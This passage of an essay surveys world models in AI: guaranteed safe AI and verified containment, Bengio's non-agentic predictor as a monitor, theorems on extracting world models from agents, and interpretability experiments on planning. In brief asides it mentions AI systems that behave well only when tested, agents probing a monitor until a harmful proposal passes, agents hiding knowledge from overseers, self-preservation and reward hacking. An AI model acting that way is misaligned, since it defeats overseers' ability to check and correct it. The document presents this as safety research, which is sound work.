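Dalrymple and colleagues want something stronger than a planner that usually avoids danger. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. They argue that testing alone can't provide comparable assurance for AI, because testers may miss a serious failure and a deceptive system might behave well only when it detects a test. Their alternative, guaranteed safe AI, has three parts: a world model that describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification, or at least a bound on the probability that it doesn't.

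A water tank is about the simplest case. Each minute a controller pumps in *u* litres, at most 6, and households draw off *w* litres, between 2 and 5. That is the world model. The specification is that the level *L* must stay between 10 and 100 litres. The verifier has to show that

10 ≤ L + u(L) − w ≤ 100

for every *L* from 10 to 100 and every *w* from 2 to 5. This holds if the controller always pumps at least 15 − L litres and at most 102 − L. At a level of 10 it must pump at least 5 litres, and at a level of 100 no more than 2. If the condition holds and the tank starts within its limits, it stays there for good. As with the braking filter, it doesn't matter how the controller makes its choices, as long as the verifier covers the whole range of levels and doesn't just sample it.

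If a pipe bursts and draws off 9 litres a minute, the tank runs dry even though the proof is still valid. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend that the model err on the side of caution, so the engineers could have allowed for draws of up to 9 litres a minute. But the pump delivers only 6, so no controller would satisfy the specification and no proof of safety would be possible. Widening a model to avoid a guarantee that fails in practice may therefore leave no guarantee at all.

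Enactivists would object that no model captures everything about the world. This is a minor problem for the tank, because a model can bound the water level while leaving out nearly everything else. It is more serious for an agent that writes software, sends email and hires people, because the definition of guaranteed safe AI requires the world model to cover all the system's potential future effects that are relevant to the specification, and nobody can list those in advance. Dalrymple and colleagues expect powerful AI to create unprecedented situations. They also acknowledge that "harm" and "causation" are not easy to formalise, and suggest using several specifications when no single one is adequate.

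ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, put £59 million into a programme based on these ideas, with Dalrymple as its first director. It originally hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does. Dalrymple's successor, Nora Ammann, wrote in the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that international consensus on this had become less likely. The programme also cancelled its machine-learning strand and moved £18 million to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said he now expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. His leading candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect infrastructure such as power grids and water systems.

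The programme has so far produced components, not a gatekeeper for a general-purpose agent. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, one team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, the notes and transcript of a 2026 podcast with Dalrymple, mentions Kolm, an early-stage database of proofs, and gives the end of 2027 as the target for usable tools.

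Dalrymple explained on the podcast that the programme aims to verify the software an AI writes, rather than prove that the AI itself is safe. It treats unsafe AI "kind of like uranium", dangerous but useful inside a well-built containment vessel. Inside the vessel, the AI writes the software and proves that it meets certain criteria, and only the software comes out. Anthropic's proofs for 123 software libraries suggest that this narrower aim is practical. Software suits the method unusually well because, hardware faults aside, a program's code already determines what it will do, and a memory error is much easier to define than harm to a person.

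For physical systems, Ammann's plan includes monitors that check whether new observations still fit the model, and backup controllers that take over if they don't. A meter on the tank would show a draw of 9 litres and trigger the alarm. This is probably the best answer so far to the objection that models can be wrong, though it needs a backup that works without the model. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents should also refine their models as they go, and build a symbolic version alongside them for a verifier to analyse. That would combine LeCun's learned models with Dalrymple's proofs, but it is a research agenda, not yet a working method for something like a kitchen.

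### A predictor that does not act

Yoshua Bengio, who also worked on the guaranteed safe AI paper, would separate prediction from action entirely. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he wrote with colleagues, warns that AI agents may pursue goals nobody gave them, such as self-preservation. It proposes a non-agentic "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict but have no goals to pursue. The system's world model would generate theories to account for what it observed, and a second component would answer questions by weighing those theories according to their probability.

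Weighing several theories can make such a system more cautious than one that relies only on the most likely theory. Suppose an agent proposes to delete some old backups. Under one theory, with a probability of 90%, the files are redundant and deleting them has a 0.1% chance of doing serious harm. Under another, with a probability of 10%, they include the only copy of something important, and the chance of harm is 50%. The overall risk is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 5%. A guardrail with a limit of 1% would block the deletion, but a system that considered only the more likely theory would allow it.

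Bengio told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that, in the short term, a non-agentic predictor could improve the monitors that companies already use on untrusted agents. This would in effect be a safety filter with a much larger world model, but it would still need a definition of harm. If an agent can submit thousands of proposals until one passes, the agent will find the predictor's errors much as a planner does. Developers could also turn the predictor into part of an agent by repeatedly querying it for the action that would best achieve a goal and taking that action.

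In 2025 Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the idea. The paper argues for a design but presents no working system, so there is no error rate to compare with those of LeCun's robots.

### Three things with one name

Brooks's complaint that people use "world model" for whatever suits them applies even within this camp. LeCun means a learned predictor that leaves out most details, Dalrymple and colleagues mean a mathematical description that a verifier can reason about, and Bengio means a set of competing theories with probabilities attached. Success with one kind of model is weak evidence that the others will work. For example, V-JEPA 2 can be used to make a robot arm pick up cups, but this doesn't show that anyone can prove the arm safe. Nor is a proof about a software library evidence that a robot can predict what a toddler will do.

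Brooks grants that the hopes people have for world models are "probably reasonable", but he is scathing about plans to learn them from agents playing video games. A game already contains a model of its world, with geometry and a little physics, which anyone could get by reading the source code or buying a licence. Similarly, when engineers already have the equations for a safety problem, as they do for brakes and water tanks, they should write the model down and check it. They have no such equations for a toddler's behaviour, so a robot working near one in a kitchen has to rely on a learned model, which is much harder to check.

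## The view that any general agent already contains a world model

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent able to achieve a wide range of goals, including ones with many steps, must have learned how its environment responds to its actions. Anyone who can question the agent can work out what it has learned. The proof makes no assumptions about how people designed or trained the agent. LeCun's complaint that today's agents can't predict the outcomes of their actions therefore can't be true of an agent that is capable enough.

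The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, present this as an answer to Brooks. They credit him with the view that all intelligent behaviour can come from model-free systems in continual contact with the world, and they accept that recent model-free agents have largely supported this view. But they argue that even if engineers don't have to build a world model into a general agent of this kind, the agent still has to learn one.

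### What counts as a general agent

The environment in the proof is a controlled Markov process. It has a finite number of states, at least two actions, and a fixed probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The agent always observes the current state and can eventually reach any state from any other. Richens and colleagues define a world model as an estimate of these probabilities with bounded error.

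A simple goal is to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can be combined into a sequence, and the number of goals in the sequence is its depth, *n*. A composite goal can be met by completing any one of several sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

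The agent is a policy that takes the goal and the history so far as input. Its failure rate, δ, measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. If the best possible robot would repair the machine 80% of the time, a robot with δ = 0.1 must repair it at least 72% of the time. The theorem assumes that the agent stays within this failure rate on every composite goal up to depth *n*, although the proof uses only a few of these goals.

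### Reading a probability from a choice

Suppose a stiff swing door opens on 30% of a hospital robot's pushes. To find out what the robot has learned about the door, a researcher can give it a goal that it can meet in either of two ways. It can flash a green light and then get at most *k* openings in ten pushes, or flash a red light and then get more than *k*. It must make ten pushes either way, so skill can't change the number of openings. The robot can only pick the likelier outcome, and the light shows which one it picked.

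| *k* | Chance of at most *k* openings | Chance of more than *k* | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Red |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Red |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Green |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Green |

A perfect agent switches from red to green at *k* = 3, which with ten pushes happens only if the door opens between about 26% and 35% of the time. The researcher therefore learns roughly how often the door opens without ever watching the robot push it. More pushes narrow the range. An imperfect agent may choose the less likely alternative when the two are almost equally likely, which makes the switching point less clear. Repeating the questions for every state, action and outcome gives a model of the whole environment.

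The error in each estimated probability P̂ is at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Each push adds two sub-goals, one for reaching and pushing the door and one for the result, and the light adds one more. A goal with 25 pushes therefore has a depth of 51. With n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the error for a door that opens half the time is at most √(0.5/45), or about 0.105. Even an agent that usually fails, with only a tenth of the best possible success rate, must know the door just as well if it keeps up that rate to a depth of 451.

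### Rare accidents

Now suppose that on 1% of pushes the door swings back and spills a tray of hot drinks. With the same depth and failure rate, the error is at most √(0.0198/45), or about 0.021. This limit is lower than the earlier 0.105, but it is still about twice the probability of the accident, so the implied model may leave the accident out.

The robot has a 0.99²⁵, or about 78%, chance of making 25 pushes without a spill, so a perfect agent bets on no spills, as would an agent that had never learned that spills were possible. A perfect agent makes the same choices for any accident with a probability below about 2.7%, and the procedure then estimates that probability as zero. A robot that pushes the door 200 times a day would spill two trays a day on average, but a safety check based on the extracted model would predict no spills.

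To guarantee an error of at most 0.001 for this accident, the agent would have to be competent at goals with a depth of about 22,000. Showing only that the accident can happen takes a much shorter goal, because a perfect agent has to bet on at least one spill once the goal includes 69 pushes. For an accident with a probability of one in a million, however, the goal would have to include about 693,000 pushes. Nobody is likely to test an agent on goals that long, and a disaster with a one-in-a-million chance per action may still be far too likely.

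The theorem does not cover permanent harm, because its proof requires that the agent can return to the same state and try again. For example, a robot that has fallen down a lift shaft may never be able to do so.

An agent may know more than the theorem guarantees. A language model that has read accident reports may know about spills without ever having had to make a choice that depended on how likely one was. But an overseer with only the theorem as evidence should assume that rare hazards are missing from the extracted model.

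### The experiment and a better test

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 random steps, then queried them with goals of depth 10 to 600. After 500 steps, or about five tries of each action in each state, the average error was 0.155 even at the greatest depth. After 10,000 steps it was 0.066 at depth 10 and 0.031 at depth 200, and goals deeper than that hardly reduced it further. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, so the procedure can work in cases that the proof doesn't cover.

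The experiment is seriously limited as an answer to Brooks, though, because its agents had explicit world models from the start. Each agent estimated the transition probabilities from its steps and planned with them. Recovering a model from the agents' choices alone was a real achievement, but the experiment couldn't show that model-free training produces one.

Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) supply better evidence in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*. They worked with model-free agents that learn values, which are estimates of the total discounted reward that will follow an action. Values for a single goal can fit many different worlds. If reaching the exit of a maze is worth 1 and each step away from it multiplies the value by 0.9, every square three steps from the exit is worth 0.9³, or about 0.73, so an action's value doesn't show which of those squares the action leads to. Values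 for a second goal elsewhere in the maze help tell the squares apart, because squares equally far from one goal are often at different distances from the other.

Their method starts with a guess about what each action does and adjusts the guess until it is consistent with the agent's values for all the goals. In a simulated building with four rooms, one goal was enough to recover an almost perfect model when moves were predictable. It took four goals when wind could blow the agent off course, and twenty when the agent could be teleported. In another test, a simulated robot arm had been trained on only four goals, all of them positions to reach. The researchers extracted its model and used it to train a new policy to reach certain rotation speeds, which the original agent had never practised. The new policy did this almost as well as possible.

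So model-free training can produce a usable world model, at least in small simulated environments. But the method needs the agent's values, policy and rewards, while the procedure of Richens and colleagues needs only the agent's choices.

### Agents that look one step ahead

An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes has to know which action is most likely to bring about the desired state at the next step, but not how likely that is. Richens and colleagues prove that even the best possible behaviour by such an agent gives no information about the transition probabilities. Suppose five buttons each have the same chance of opening a door. All five are then equally good choices, whether that chance is 1% or 99%.

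This fits Allen's lowest layer, which only moved away from nearby objects. Herbert carried out a single task with several stages. Nobody could ask it to fetch at most three cans in ten attempts, or to do anything else its programmers hadn't built in. The theorem is about agents that accept many different goals, so Brooks's robots aren't counterexamples to it.

Agents can fall between Herbert and a general agent. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) proposes to measure how much information about the world a policy contains when the policy is too limited for anyone to recover a full model from it. For most existing robots, asking how much information the policy contains seems more useful than asking whether the robot has a world model.

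### Getting the model from the agent

Guaranteed safe AI and Bengio's Scientist AI both need an accurate model of an agent's environment. Richens and colleagues worry that model-free agents will become capable in environments that people can't yet model. They propose extracting the missing model from the agents. The model would be more accurate the more competent an agent is at long tasks. Richens and colleagues expect safety problems such as reward hacking (scoring well without doing what people wanted) to matter most in these tasks.

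The procedure is far from practical. The small world in the experiment has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 combinations of state, action and outcome. With 25 attempts per goal and an efficient search for the switching point, each combination takes about five questions, or 10,000 in all. A world with a million states and five actions has five trillion combinations, and the files on an ordinary computer can be in far more than a million states. Richens and colleagues call for methods that scale better.

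A more basic difficulty is that the overseer must already know the agent's goal. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a world model. The new procedure derives a world model from a policy and a goal, and it assumes that the agent is trying to achieve the goal it was given. Much of the concern about advanced AI is that an agent may be pursuing something else. If the hospital robot had a reason to hide what it knew about the door, it could flash the wrong light.

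### Agents that gamble or can't see everything

The 2025 theorem covers only agents that never randomise and always observe the true state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions but requires a failure rate below one half. This is because an agent that tosses a coin to choose a light and then does its best will succeed at least half as often as the best possible agent, yet nothing about the environment can be inferred from its choice of light. The guarantee is also weaker. With 25 pushes and δ = 0.1, the error for a door that opens half the time is at most about 0.19, up from 0.105 under the 2025 theorem. For the 1% spill, the bound is about 0.087, up from 0.021.

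The result for agents that can't see everything is odder. A robot with no sensors could satisfy the either-or goal by flashing the right light and then moving at random until it had pushed the door often enough. It might never know that it had succeeded. It would only have to know which alternative was more likely, and the proof relies on that knowledge. Cifuentes points out that the result fails if the goals concern only what the agent observes. If every state looks the same, the best agent for such goals doesn't need to know how the states differ.

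*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) examines what such agents must remember. If two histories lead to the same current observation but call for clearly different predictions about future observations, a competent agent has to keep them apart in memory. It can do this without identifying the hidden state of the world. For example, a robot may have to remember that a door was jammed this morning without knowing what jammed it.

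Nayebi also assumes only that the agent does well on average, which is enough because an agent that often picks a clearly worse alternative will succeed noticeably less often. Suppose one alternative succeeds 70% of the time and the other 30%. An agent that picks the worse one with probability *w* succeeds with probability 0.7 − 0.4*w*. If its success rate is 10% below the best possible, at 63% instead of 70%, *w* must be 17.5%, so the agent still clearly favours the better alternative. When the alternatives succeed 51% and 49% of the time, always choosing the worse one lowers the success rate by only about 4%. An agent can therefore ignore distinctions that make little difference to its goals, and no theorem of this kind can guarantee that it learns distinctions on which its goals never depend.

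When the agent observes the true state, the recovered probabilities describe the effects of its actions, not merely what tends to follow them. For the disconnected crossing button, they would correspond to P(change | do(press)). This partly answers Goddu and colleagues, because an agent that competently pursued a range of goals at the crossing would have to know that the button does nothing. But its choices wouldn't show what would have happened on a particular occasion if it had acted differently.

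### World models in pieces

No realistic agent is equally good at everything. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that an imperfect, non-random agent that acts only on the current state and its goal will exceed any fixed failure rate on goals of some depth. Small flaws add up over a long task, as they did for the automated cook.

They therefore certify an agent's knowledge one transition at a time, using goals that depend on that transition alone. This gives a much tighter guarantee for certified transitions. In one comparison with goals of depth 100, the error was guaranteed to be at most 0.67%, compared with 5.31% under the 2025 bound. They then placed a key and a door on certified transitions in a maze of 625 squares, and an agent fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly ideal route. When they put a pen and some paper on transitions that had failed certification,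 the agent wandered erratically and often got stuck in loops. These agents also planned with an explicit model, so the test shows that certification can find the reliable parts of a model already known to exist.

To certify an agent, the overseer needs a good independent estimate of the true probability, from a simulator or from records, to compare with the agent's choices. This limits the use of certification for safety, because it can confirm that an agent has learned about a hazard people have already measured but can't reveal one they have missed.

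Lu and colleagues also show why failures are hard to interpret. If an agent does badly, one can construct a false model of the world in which its behaviour would be competent. A robot that keeps driving into a glass wall would be doing well if the wall weren't there. Nobody can tell from its behaviour alone whether it is wrong about the wall or plans badly.

### The good regulator theorem

The claim that successful control requires a model is much older than this work. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, concluded that there was no longer any question that the brain must model its environment. The paper has more than 1,700 citations, according to *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, but people dispute whether it proves what its title claims.

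Conant and Ashby prove a modest result. A regulator responds to a system to keep the outcomes steady. They measure steadiness by the entropy of the outcomes, −Σ p(z) log p(z), which is zero if the same outcome *z* always occurs. They show that the simplest of the regulators that minimize this entropy always gives the same response to a given state of the system. They mean only this mapping from states to responses when they call the regulator a model.

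A thermostat that turns the heating on when a room is cold and off when it is warm has a model in this sense. The mapping contains no information about how fast the room warms up or what would happen if somebody opened a window. Richens and colleagues object that the mapping could even assign the same action to every state, so a switch stuck at "on" would count as a model of any room in which constant heating gave the steadiest temperature. Low entropy also doesn't guarantee a good outcome, since the temperature of a room that is always at 40 °C has zero entropy. Conant and Ashby acknowledged that other regulators could be just as successful without being models, though these would be unnecessarily complex.

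Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that the definition is far too permissive because it applies to systems that use no internal model. Thobani requires a model to make predictions that represent features of the system, in a form that the agent can use to guide its behaviour. By that standard, the 1970 theorem is no evidence against Brooks. The 2025 theorem comes much closer to meeting the prediction requirement, since the probabilities it recovers have to match the real environment, but it doesn't establish that the agent uses them.

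### What a thermostat believes

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, defend the old slogan by changing what it means. They work in artificial life, which has many examples of simple creatures that do their jobs with no apparent model. They prove that an observer can interpret any successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them sensibly in response to sensory input.

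One of their examples is a thermostat that keeps a room between 19 and 25 °C. Suppose it turns the heating on when the temperature falls to 20 and off when it rises to 24, and the room warms or cools by one degree a minute. Once this cycle is running, the temperature is between 20 and 23 whenever the thermostat is set to "on", and between 21 and 24 whenever it is set to "off". An observer can therefore treat each setting as a belief that the temperature is in the corresponding range.

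These beliefs change as a reasonable person's would. Somebody who thought the room was between 20 and 23 would expect 21 to 24 after a minute of heating. If the sensor hasn't reported 24, that leaves 21 to 23, which is consistent with the belief assigned to "on". If it has reported 24, the thermostat switches to "off", and 24 is consistent with the belief assigned to "off". The thermostat also acts appropriately on its beliefs, because every temperature they allow is within the permitted range.

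But the thermostat has only two settings and makes no predictions. The observer chose the thermostat's goal, knew how fast the room warms and worked out which temperatures go with which setting. Another observer could choose a different goal and ascribe different beliefs. Virgo and colleagues acknowledge that an observer imposes such models from outside, though regularities in the system's behaviour have to make the interpretation possible.

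Some of these interpretations are trivial. A doorstop does its job by staying where it is, so one can ascribe to it only one belief, that the door is in an acceptable position, and that belief never changes. A detective who questions witnesses and eliminates suspects is at the other extreme, since the beliefs one would ascribe to the detective change with every clue. Virgo and colleagues place many simple artificial creatures in between. Unlike Conant and Ashby, they don't conclude that a designer should begin by building a model.

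The probabilities that Richens and colleagues recover depend less on the observer. A researcher decides what counts as a state and which goals to offer, but can't then choose how often the door opens. The theorems differ in this way because Virgo and colleagues require only that the agent succeed at one task, which may take very little knowledge.

### What is left of Brooks's claim

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is "no model-free path to general agents". Engineers can still train an agent without building a world model component, as Letcher and colleagues did. But if the theorem's assumptions hold, the behaviour of any general agent must contain information about how the world works.

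That information need not be a representation that the agent uses. Suppose an engineer with a perfect model of the hospital works out the best action for every goal and every history, stores the answers in an enormous table and deletes the model. A robot that looked up its actions in the table would pass every test above, and a researcher could recover the probability that the door opens. But nothing in the robot would predict what the door would do. Richens and colleagues accept the general point, writing that their theorem proves the existence of a world model in the agent's policy, "not its specific use (e.g. for planning)". They make no deeper claim about what the agent knows.

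No real system could work from such a table. Cifuentes points out that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so the table would soon outgrow any memory. It is therefore plausible that a system that is good at long and varied tasks computes something like predictions as it works. This argument rests on memory limits and is not part of anyone's proof.

Brooks could accept most of this, since he allowed partial models of the world, and Toto had one. But the theorem counts against the stronger reading of his slogan, that a system could become as versatile as a person without any predictive knowledge of its own. It is not evidence for the central store of symbols he rejected, since the information could be spread across billions of weights.

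The distinction between having information and using it matters when somebody wants to correct an agent. If the hospital robot consults an internal estimate of how often drinks spill at the door, an engineer who finds and raises that estimate can make the robot take another route. If the estimate exists only as a pattern in the robot's choices, the engineer has no internal estimate to raise, and editing the extracted model changes only the engineer's description of the robot. To find out which kind of robot they have, engineers need to alter its internal states and see whether its choices change.

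## What experiments find inside trained models

Researchers have altered the internal states of game-playing networks and language models to see whether their behaviour changes. Some of these networks contained plans, or parts of a world model, that nobody had built into them. Others made excellent predictions without such coherent internal structure.

### Reading an internal state and changing it

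A neural network turns its input into lists of numbers called activations, and each layer computes new activations from the previous layer's. A probe is a small separate classifier that researchers train to read one particular fact from those numbers. The commonest kind is linear. It has a list of weights **w**ₖ for each possible answer *k*, and gives that answer the score

sₖ = **w**ₖ · **g**,

where **g** is the list of activations. The probe's reading is the answer with the highest score.

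In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used such probes on a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Each layer of the network has 32 activations for every square of the board. One probe uses these activations to predict whether the player will later push a box off that square and, if so, in which of four directions. The probe has only 160 weights, one for each pairing of the 32 activations with the five possible answers, which is too few to compute much itself. Trained on 3,000 games and tested on 1,000 others, it did far better than a similar probe that read the board directly, so the network must have computed something about its own future moves.

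Finding information in a network with a probe doesn't show that the network uses it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that only ever outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its later outputs, but the model needs no plan to produce them.

Researchers test whether the network uses a state by changing the activations. They can add **w**ₖ to **g**, which raises the score of answer *k*, or overwrite the activations with a copy from another run. If the network relies on the state, its behaviour should change to match the new reading. A change without a match is weak evidence because random damage also changes behaviour, so a careful experiment includes random alterations for comparison. Even a match leaves some doubt because, as Ma and Rui (2026) note in *Where's the Plan?*, a state might influence the output only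 when researchers insert it artificially.

### The board inside an Othello network

Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, describe the best-known early experiment, from 2022. Li and colleagues trained a small language model on more than a million randomly played games of Othello, in which two players capture each other's discs on a 64-square board. The model received only the sequence of moves, without a picture of the board or the rules, and learned to continue with legal moves. Probes could read the whole board from the model's middle layers. When the researchers altered the activations so that the probes read a different board, the model's predictions of legal moves changed to match.

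So a network can acquire a usable model of a small world by predicting sequences. Yildirim and Paul doubt that this result carries over easily to ordinary language. Othello has few parts, each square has its own symbol, and the training games covered the possibilities densely. Nobody could make a similar list of the parts of the world that people write about.

Othello networks also seem to represent the board less completely than the probes suggest. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave each board position a random label, 0 or 1, trained an Othello network further on 100 labelled move sequences, and looked at how it labelled others. A network that relies on board positions should give two sequences the same label if they lead to the same board. The researchers repeated this 100 times and scored the results from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect).

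One of the networks was a transformer, the type used in today's language models. The move it ranked highest was legal 99.9% of the time, but it scored only 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer with no training on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84. The trained network was more likely to confuse two boards if they allowed the same legal moves. When the researchers trained another network to reproduce the board, the board it produced often had discs wrong but still allowed exactly the right set of legal moves. The network had recovered "enough of" the board for its earlier training task.

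A partial representation of the board is still useful. Vafa and colleagues also trained transformers to predict which colour had more discs. A transformer already trained on Othello moves was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one without that training. The difference is hard to explain if the first network had learned only which moves tend to follow which.

### Plans in a network trained without a model

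Some careless moves in Sokoban can't be undone, because the player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. Bush and colleagues trained their agent for 250 million moves with model-free reinforcement learning. They counted the agent as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

When the researchers drew their probes' readings for all the squares as arrows, the arrows traced routes from boxes to targets before the agent moved. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the readings became better predictions of what it then did. In some games, a route that ran into an obstacle disappeared and a longer one replaced it. The evidence that the agent evaluated its plans consists mainly of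 such examples, so it is weaker than the rest.

The researchers then altered the plans. They built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and 200 with two such routes for a box. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. The researchers added the weights for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. Depending on the layer, this worked in 90% to 99% of cases for the agent's route and 56% to 81% for the box's. Random alterations of similar size worked in about 30% of cases for the agent and between 4% and 32% for the box.

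Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in another network of this type. Its memory consists of 96 channels, each with one value for every square of the board. They found that 59 of these channels represent future moves. For example, a high value on one square of a "right" channel means that a box there will go right. The weights connecting these channels extend a route by one square in the direction of the push, so the weights encode where the box will be after the push. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a route and erase its last few steps. Another route can then grow in their place.

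Erasing what the 59 channels had stored from earlier steps cut the rate of solved levels by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the 59 still cut the rate by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased can't fully explain the difference. The researchers also used what they had learned to improve the network, which had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. When they multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.4, it solved a 40 × 40 level.

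The Sokoban agent is the clearest evidence that a system trained only to act can still learn to predict and plan. Pengi kicked an ice cube because of what was on the screen at that moment, whereas the Sokoban agent pushes a box along a route it worked out beforehand. Its knowledge of what a push does is a partial, implicit world model. Brooks might still recognise the design, because the agent's routes spread from square to square and, as with Toto's map, no central program reads or maintains them.

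The agent has unusually favourable conditions, however. Its memory has the same layout as the board, it makes three rounds of computation before each move, and it sees all of a small world that has no chance events. Bush and colleagues found similar signs of planning in a different type of network and in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

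### Rhyme words chosen in advance

Language models produce one word or word fragment at a time, so they might improvise a rhyme when they reach the end of a line. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, using Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They trained a stand-in network to imitate parts of the model using 30 million "features", many of which are active only for a recognisable concept. They used the stand-in to form hypotheses and checked them by altering the original model.

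Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, Claude ended the line with "habit" instead and changed the earlier words to fit. Altering the features at other positions had no effect. The researchers also activated features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and Claude ended the line with the corresponding word in 70% of cases.

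Behaviour therefore changed to match the altered state. But the researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They suggest that either Claude sometimes doesn't plan or the stand-in doesn't capture some of its plans. Their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Ma and Rui's work on open models shows why reading a state isn't enough. In the largest models of three families, they could use probes to read the coming rhyme at the line break. They then copied in activations from a run whose first line ended in a different word, such as "fear" instead of "fright", and counted how often the new line rhymed with the substituted word.

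| Model | Copied at the rhyme word | Copied at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the information at the line break. Ma and Rui traced most of the effect to five of its attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. The percentages come from only five pairs of prompts, with 20 attempts each, but the contrast is too large to be due to chance sampling within those pairs.

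Models in the Qwen family can rhyme without such a plan. Hanna and Ameisen found that they write most of the second line largely without taking its ending into account. As the end approaches, other features become active and direct the model's attention back to the end of the first line, where it finds the sound it has to match. The model doesn't need to keep track of the rhyme in the meantime because the word is still in the text. This is very close to Brooks's slogan that the world is its own best model, with the text in place of the world.

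In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models and reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that implicit planning is universal, even in models with a billion parameters. Altering activations at the end of the first line changed both the rhyme in the next line and some of the words leading up to it. The alteration usually had the most effect when made at the first line's rhyme word. When steered towards a rhyme in "-ight", one model replaced "Soaring above where true joy will sing" with "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

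The disagreement is partly about what counts as planning. Altering the model's processing at the rhyme word changes what it later attends to, so this can change the rhyme even if the model hasn't planned one. The changes earlier in the line are better evidence of planning, but Hanna and Ameisen applied a stricter test in the Qwen models. They steered a model towards a new rhyme and checked whether the resulting line made that rhyme easier to reach than the original line did, but found little difference. The coming rhyme may affect the wording of a line even if the model didn't build the line around it.

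Qwen models do plan over shorter distances. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to represent "accountant" before it can choose "an". The 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right, while the two smallest models always chose "a". Suppressing the features for the planned word made "an" less likely, and amplifying them corrected many failures. Hanna and Ameisen concluded that planning improves with model size, but piecemeal, with separate mechanisms for different tasks.

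All these language models are modest by current standards. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Haiku in October 2024, and Qwen's 14-billion-parameter model is far less capable than the systems that now produce research mathematics. If planning continues to increase with model size, today's strongest models probably plan more than the models in these experiments did. This is an extrapolation, however, and the rhyming results show that two models of similar size can differ considerably.

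### Good predictions without a coherent model

Other researchers have looked for a coherent model and not found one. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The network predicted turns well, but the street map they reconstructed from its predictions was incoherent. Such errors can go unnoticed on ordinary journeys but become serious when a street is closed, because the driver then needs to know how the remaining streets connect. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, cite the taxi network when they call the evidence that language models have world models "at best mixed". Mullainathan and Rambachan also worked on the taxi study, so their assessment is not independent of it.

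Vafa and colleagues followed it with planets. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, each given as a sequence of positions. It predicted the next positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would mean that the predictions accounted for all the variation. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

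where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, and *r* is the distance between them. A network that already used this law to predict orbits should need only a few examples.

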